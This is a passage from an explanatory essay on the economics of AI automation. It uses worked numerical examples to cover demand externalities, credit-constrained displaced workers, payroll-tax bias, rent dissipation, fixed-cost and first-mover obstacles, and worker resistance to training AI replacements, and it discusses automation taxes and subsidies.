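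Other extensions allow wages and output to change. If layoffs pushed the cost of a worker down to 80, *s* would be 50 and ℓ would be 28, so firms would choose 0.50, although 0.22 would maximize their joint profit. Lower wages reduce both automation and the excess, but they also reduce the pay of people who still have jobs. When machines produce more than workers, firms automate more to win customers, but none gets ahead of its rivals. The paper counts this as a larger excess because total spending does not rise. It also acknowledges that its measure, which is in money, understates what consumers gain when the same spending buys more goods.

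A left-wing essay in Unpopular Front accepts the mechanism but argues that the tax is too weak, and calls for social coordination of investment. It compares the model with the economist James Crotty's idea of "competitively coerced investment", in which firms invest because they fear that rivals will do so first. That comparison fits the extension with more productive machines better than the baseline, where a firm would choose the same automation rate even if its rivals automated nothing.

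So far, spending on AI seems to be adding to demand. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, model firms that must train workers and reorganise before a new technology pays off. In their model, the initial investment boom raises total demand and inflation before productivity improves. Data from large US banks show that investment credit commitments to firms in industries that supply the AI build-out have grown about 6% more since early 2023 than those to other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' loan rates rose more. A shortage of demand could still follow when the building slows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as signs of this, and accept that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. The payroll data in the last section are consistent with this, since overall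 employment is still growing.

### Workers who cannot wait

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason why firms can automate too much even if total spending does not fall. Displaced workers take time to move to new jobs, and many cannot borrow in the meantime. Suppose automation costs a worker $30,000 this year and brings $33,000 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, that is a gain, and a worker with savings could live off them until then. A worker with no savings and no credit may miss rent payments, and might need $45,000 next year to make up for losing $30,000 now. A firm that compares costs and savings at the market interest rate ignores this worker's greater need for money now.

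In an earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) conclude that a government without better ways to help these workers should slow automation, even if it does not want to redistribute income. According to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022), the research implied that automation should proceed at half its speed. The argument is more about how fast firms automate than how much they eventually automate. Firms could still end up automating 70% of positions, but more slowly, so that fewer people would be looking for new work at once. Loans or income support while workers change jobs would address the same problem, and could be better than a tax if the government could get the money to the right people.

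Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, also find that markets do not reach the best outcome on their own. In one long-run outcome of their model, productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23%, with half of that fall in the first five years. The best subsidy to jobs at risk from AI raises welfare by 26.6% in the short run and by more than 50% in the long run. There is reason to be cautious about gains this large, especially because plausible changes to the model's numbers can leave it without a unique outcome.

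### When a worker's cost to the firm misleads

Taxes can make employing a worker cost a firm more than it costs society. The economist Raghuram Rajan points out in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* that an American firm pays social security contributions for every worker but not for AI. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue more broadly that the US tax system favours capital over labour.

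Suppose $8,000 of the $100,000 that a worker costs is payroll tax, and machines bear no similar tax. The firm saves $70,000 by automating a position, but $8,000 of that is lost government revenue, so society saves only $62,000. The firm automates 70% of its positions when 62% would be best. The loss is only $320 per position, because the positions between 62% and 70% are nearly worth automating. The bias toward automation does more damage where machines are barely cheaper than people. A machine that costs $95,000 saves the firm $5,000 but costs society $3,000 more than the worker does. This treats payroll tax as a pure tax. To the extent that workers value the pension rights it buys, it is part of their pay and the bias is smaller.

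Rajan suggests a tax on the AI tokens a firm uses, low at first and then rising, possibly combined with a tax credit for training workers. Tokens are easier to count than automated positions, at least when the supplier is domestic, but they are only a rough guide to how many workers AI displaces. A radiologist who consults an AI on every scan may use more tokens than a program that replaces a clerk. A fixed charge per token would also soon exceed the token's price if prices keep falling 13-fold a year.

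High pay can also lead firms to automate too much. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 in a well-paid industry but could earn, and produce, only $75,000 elsewhere. Replacing the worker with a machine that costs $90,000 saves the firm $10,000. But the economy loses $15,000, because the $90,000 machine frees a worker who adds only $75,000 in the next job. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms have a particular incentive to automate jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere. Unlike the demand externality, this premium can lead firms to automate the wrong jobs as well as too many. A uniform tax on automation would do little to change which jobs firms automate, since it would also discourage automating jobs that pay no premium.

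### Reasons for too little automation

The demand externality can also work in reverse. If displaced workers moved to jobs that paid 20% more than their old ones, each automated position would add 10 to the sector's sales. The best joint rate would be 0.80, but competing firms would stop at about 0.70, so the right policy would be to subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention data-centre construction as a possible source of such jobs, but consider this case unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

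Fixed costs are a more common obstacle. Even when a shared system would save its users more than it costs to build, a supplier may not be able to charge enough to cover that cost. Suppose a scan-reading system costs $3.5 million and would save ten hospitals $500,000 each over its life, or $5 million in total. If each hospital bargains to keep half of its saving, the supplier receives only $2.5 million and does not build the system.

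Competition can similarly discourage a firm from being the first to automate. Suppose working out how to automate a process costs $1 million and then saves $400,000 a year for ten years. If rivals copy the method after two years and prices fall to match the lower costs, the first firm would earn back only $800,000. It therefore doesn't automate, even though customers would have gained far more than $1 million. In the demand model, falling prices are a loss to firms, but here they account for most of the benefit.

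The workers who know a job best can also hold automation back. In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) describe how Meta installed software in April 2026 that recorded employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train its AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and by June the company had scaled it back. In the paper's model, workers training their replacements can do their jobs normally but withhold what the AI needs, for example by dealing with customers on unrecorded channels. They also have less to fear from dismissal when their jobs are about to end. A firm that pays only wages has to pay these workers more, so it may train AI too slowly or not adopt it. Gans and Landry find that a bonus on completion removes the delay if workers trust the firm to pay it.

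A tax on automated positions would add to some of these obstacles. In the earlier example with a fixed cost of $490,000 a year, automation was profitable for any firm with more than 20 positions. With a tax of $35,000 per automated position and no rebate tied to automation, a firm needs more than 80. That higher threshold is right if each automated position costs other firms $35,000 in sales. If the loss is only $1,400, as when workers spend 2% of their income in the sector, the tax reduces joint profit by about $5,600 per position among large firms that still automate, compared with about $10 if automation were untaxed. In the quadratic model with many firms, a tax does more good than harm only if it is less than twice the true loss, and nobody has yet measured that loss for AI.
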